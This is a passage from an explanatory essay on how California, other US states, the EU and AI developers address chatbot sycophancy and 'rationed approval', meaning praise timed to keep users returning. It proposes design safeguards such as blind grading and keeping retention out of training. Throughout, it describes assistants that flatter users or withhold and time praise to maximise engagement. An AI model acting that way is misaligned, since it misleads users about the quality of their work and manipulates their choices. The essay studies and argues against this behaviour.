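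Industry groups led by TechNet also opposed the bill, mostly for other reasons. In their letter in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), they objected that the definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose assistants, that audits and reports would cost too much, and that private citizens could sue over trivial violations.

The ban on rewards was still in the bill in July, but the amendments of 4 September removed it. They also dropped independent audits, exempted some video-game characters and smart speakers, and required regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human only for users known to be minors. *California Is Cracking Down on 'Companion Chatbots' With This New Law* (Rumage, 2025) attributes the ban's removal to negotiations, and nobody involved seems to have given a more specific reason in public. According to AI News' *A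 California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025), the bill's co-author, Josh Becker, defended the amended version in general terms, telling TechCrunch that it avoided demands that were technically impossible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing".

Several supporters withdrew their backing. Rumage reports that the pediatricians left over the changes, and the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media called the result "basically a Nothing Burger". But even critics paid little attention to the loss of the rewards ban. Haworth's *SB 243* (2025), the letter withdrawing Tech Oversight California's support, lists four objections to the amendments, none of them about the ban. The Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written a week after the deletion, still quotes the EFF's argument against the deleted wording.

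The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to:

- tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which refers users at risk to crisis services
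- remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material
- report each year, from July 2027, on their crisis referrals and protocols
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A companion could ration approval without violating the law.

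### Would the deleted words have covered praise?

The bill never defined "rewards", and people interpreted the word differently. AI News describes special messages, storylines and rare responses or personalities that users of Replika and Character.AI could unlock. These are similar to prizes in a game, and praise for an essay isn't obviously one of them. The Assembly's privacy committee read the word more broadly, to include emotional cues such as an unprompted "I miss you". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) paraphrased the clause as a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule". On that reading, praise would count as a reward whenever it worked as a reinforcer.

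The broad reading has the awkward effect of covering honest praise. Someone who writes strong and weak essays in no particular order will get such praise after one essay, then after three more, then after two, which from the outside is also a reward after an inconsistent number of actions. The table shows how the literal wording applies to the four assistants in the ten-essay example, and to one that praises every third essay regardless of quality.

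| Assistant | Does its praise follow the quality of the essay? | Does its praise come after an inconsistent number of essays? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Yes |
| Flattering | No | No |
| Random | No | Yes |
| Rationing | No | Yes |
| Every third essay | No | No |

The clause would have applied to the honest assistant but not to the flatterer, so a company worried about being sued could have complied most easily by having its assistant praise everything. The clause would also have missed approval given in a regular pattern. That pattern might be more effective than an irregular one, since RaCaS, the winning entry in the competition to steer people's choices, used regularly timed rewards.

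The other half of the sentence might have covered an assistant that flatters users, but it was even broader, since a language tutor that suggests practising again tomorrow is also encouraging increased usage. The Assembly's judiciary committee seems to have noticed this problem, because its analysis at one point describes the bill as targeting "excessive" engagement, a word that wasn't in the clause.

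Courts would probably have interpreted "reasonable steps" sensibly and not penalised honest feedback. They would also have heard few cases about essays. The judiciary committee explained that a plaintiff would need a concrete injury, such as a worsened mental health condition, and an inflated opinion of one's essay would be unlikely to qualify. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have checked compliance even if no one had been injured.

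A better clause would forbid companies from letting a chatbot's approval depend on whether the user is likely to leave or return. It would still allow honest feedback, because an essay's quality doesn't depend on whether its writer is about to leave. An auditor could test compliance by changing only the sign that the user is about to leave, as described earlier, and checking whether the approval changes. The clause would not cover praise given at random, even if the company kept it because of its effect on users.

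### What California did next

The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. Padilla returned in January 2026 with SB 300, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes as tightening the rules on sexual material. SB 300 didn't restore the rewards clause.

A broader bill, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and obliges companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm.

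The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood on 25 June, eleven weeks before it was signed. That version required measures to stop chatbots from giving children "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Validation was excessive when it was likely to impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. This test closely follows California's existing definition of a dark pattern, or manipulative interface.

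This definition fits rationed approval better than the 2025 clause did. Because it says "purpose or effect", nobody has to prove intent, so it can cover a habit that an algorithm picked up by accident. Honest praise is still allowed as long as its main effect is to inform. But the definition covers only validation. If a rationing assistant praises a child's weak essay because the child is about to leave, that reply might break the rule. If it responds to the same child's strong essay with indifference, the rule doesn't apply because the reply validates nothing, even though the indifference makes the later praise believable.

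Other parts of the June version would have made rationing harder without mentioning it. A chatbot couldn't have discouraged a child from taking breaks or suggested that the child needed to return often. The default limits would have been one hour per conversation and two hours per day. Companies would have had to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. A chatbot without memory can still react to "I might stop here", but it can't use a week of cool replies to decide when to give a warm one. But deletion would also stop a tutoring chatbot from recognising that a child's essay is better than last week's.

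The version also called for yearly independent audits and gave qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated results. To tell whether an assistant's praise depends on the user leaving, the researchers would need separate results for users who were leaving and users who were not.

Lawmakers found it easier to be specific about social media. A companion law signed the same day requires platforms either to remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to bar those users.

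### Other American laws and the European Union

The first laws elsewhere in the United States were mostly about disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that New York requires companions to identify themselves as AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours, and to make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. Maine requires a clear notice, and Utah requires one before people use a chatbot or when they ask. Disclosure protects people from mistaking a program for a person, but it does little about rationed approval, because a user can know that a machine is praising an essay and still believe the praise.

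Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and it must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

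Rationed approval could meet most of these conditions. It gives users a false picture of their work, and some of them stay or return because of it. A company could argue that a learned habit isn't "purposeful", but the word "effect" and the Act's preamble, under which a provider needn't intend the harm, both count against that defence.

Showing significant harm is the greater obstacle. In the praise model, even the user who enjoyed surprise came back only slightly more often when praise was rationed, and two extra essays and some unjustified pride aren't significant harm. A lonely user who gives up sleep, money or friends for a companion that is affectionate at irregular intervals might be significantly harmed, but a regulator would have to show that the pattern of affection was responsible, not the affection itself. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age,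 disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm threshold.

The threshold is reasonable, since a ban on all influence that keeps people using a product would cover most advertising. But it makes the Act a poor tool against small effects on many people, the form that rationing would most plausibly take.

European consumer law may eventually fill part of the gap. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, with addictive design among its subjects, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agreed to it. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok rest on the Digital Services Act, which was written for online platforms and search engines and doesn't automatically apply to chatbots.

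### What developers' own rules say

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, which says the assistant should help users, not flatter them, and should give constructive criticism when they want feedback. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to avoid flattery and not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It says people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

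A rule against flattery doesn't stop an assistant from rationing approval. Anthropic's rule on engagement comes closer, since an assistant that saved its warmth for users who were about to leave would clearly be breaking it. But these documents govern the model's conduct, while the company chooses between finished versions of the model. A version that happened to ration praise might follow every rule anyone thought to test, and then win an A/B test on return visits.

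Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI had published its guidance on sycophancy by February 2025, two months before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw.

### Designing against rationed approval

The most direct approach is to keep return visits out of both the training reward and the decision about which version to release. An algorithm can't learn to raise a figure that never affects its training or selection. The company loses useful information, though, because people come back to things that help them, and a sudden drop in visits may be the first sign of a fault.

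As a compromise, developers could block a release because retention fell but never approve one because it rose. They would investigate a version that lost a tenth of its users, but a gain of a tenth wouldn't count in a version's favour. This still isn't neutral, because an honest assistant that solves problems quickly may get fewer visits than its predecessor and fail the check. Developers can also end up optimising for retention indirectly by rewarding other signals, such as Meta's hearts or Chai's next messages.

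Another approach is to have one model grade the essay without seeing the conversation and a second write the reply, which is allowed to praise only what the grade supports. A message such as "I might stop here" can't affect the grade because the grader never receives it. If the second model ignored the grade in one reply in ten, whether or not the user hinted at leaving, those hints could change the rate of praise by at most 10 percentage points.

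Blind grading has drawbacks beyond the extra computing. The grader isn't told that the writer is nine years old, or that this draft is much better than the last. A company could pass such facts along, but Tan and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a model is told who the student is. The method also suits essays better than companionship, because a user talking about a bad day at work hasn't submitted anything to grade. And an assistant can still convey approval through its tone, for example by reporting a middling grade with great affection.

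Limiting training to single turns removes the incentive to disappoint a user now for a bigger return later, but not the incentive to flatter. In the praise model, an algorithm that looks no further than the next visit praises everything. A company could penalise the algorithm for praising weak work. If the penalty outweighed the gain from praise, which is at most 50 percentage points for the three imaginary users, the algorithm would do best by praising strong essays and not weak ones, as the honest assistant does. Applying the penalty requires a reliable judgement of quality, so single-turn training works best with a separate grader.

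Single-turn training also has drawbacks. It gives up what a model can learn from whole conversations, which seems to have improved the timing of advice from Tencent's chatbot. It also doesn't stop a company from selecting versions of the assistant over a longer period. If a company does train on longer outcomes, the penalty should also apply when the assistant withholds praise from strong work, because withholding it is otherwise the easiest way to make later praise a pleasant surprise.

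Finally, a company can let users set the tone. Someone who chooses blunt feedback has agreed to go without compliments, which removes much of the worry that withholding them breaks the terms of the relationship. But the setting controls how warm an assistant is on average, not when it is warm, so a user who picks "encouraging" could still get most of the encouragement when they are about to leave.

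Many people will also choose flattery, as just over half did in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A company could let that choice soften the assistant's tone without changing its judgement, so the assistant would still tell someone that their essay is weak, but more gently.
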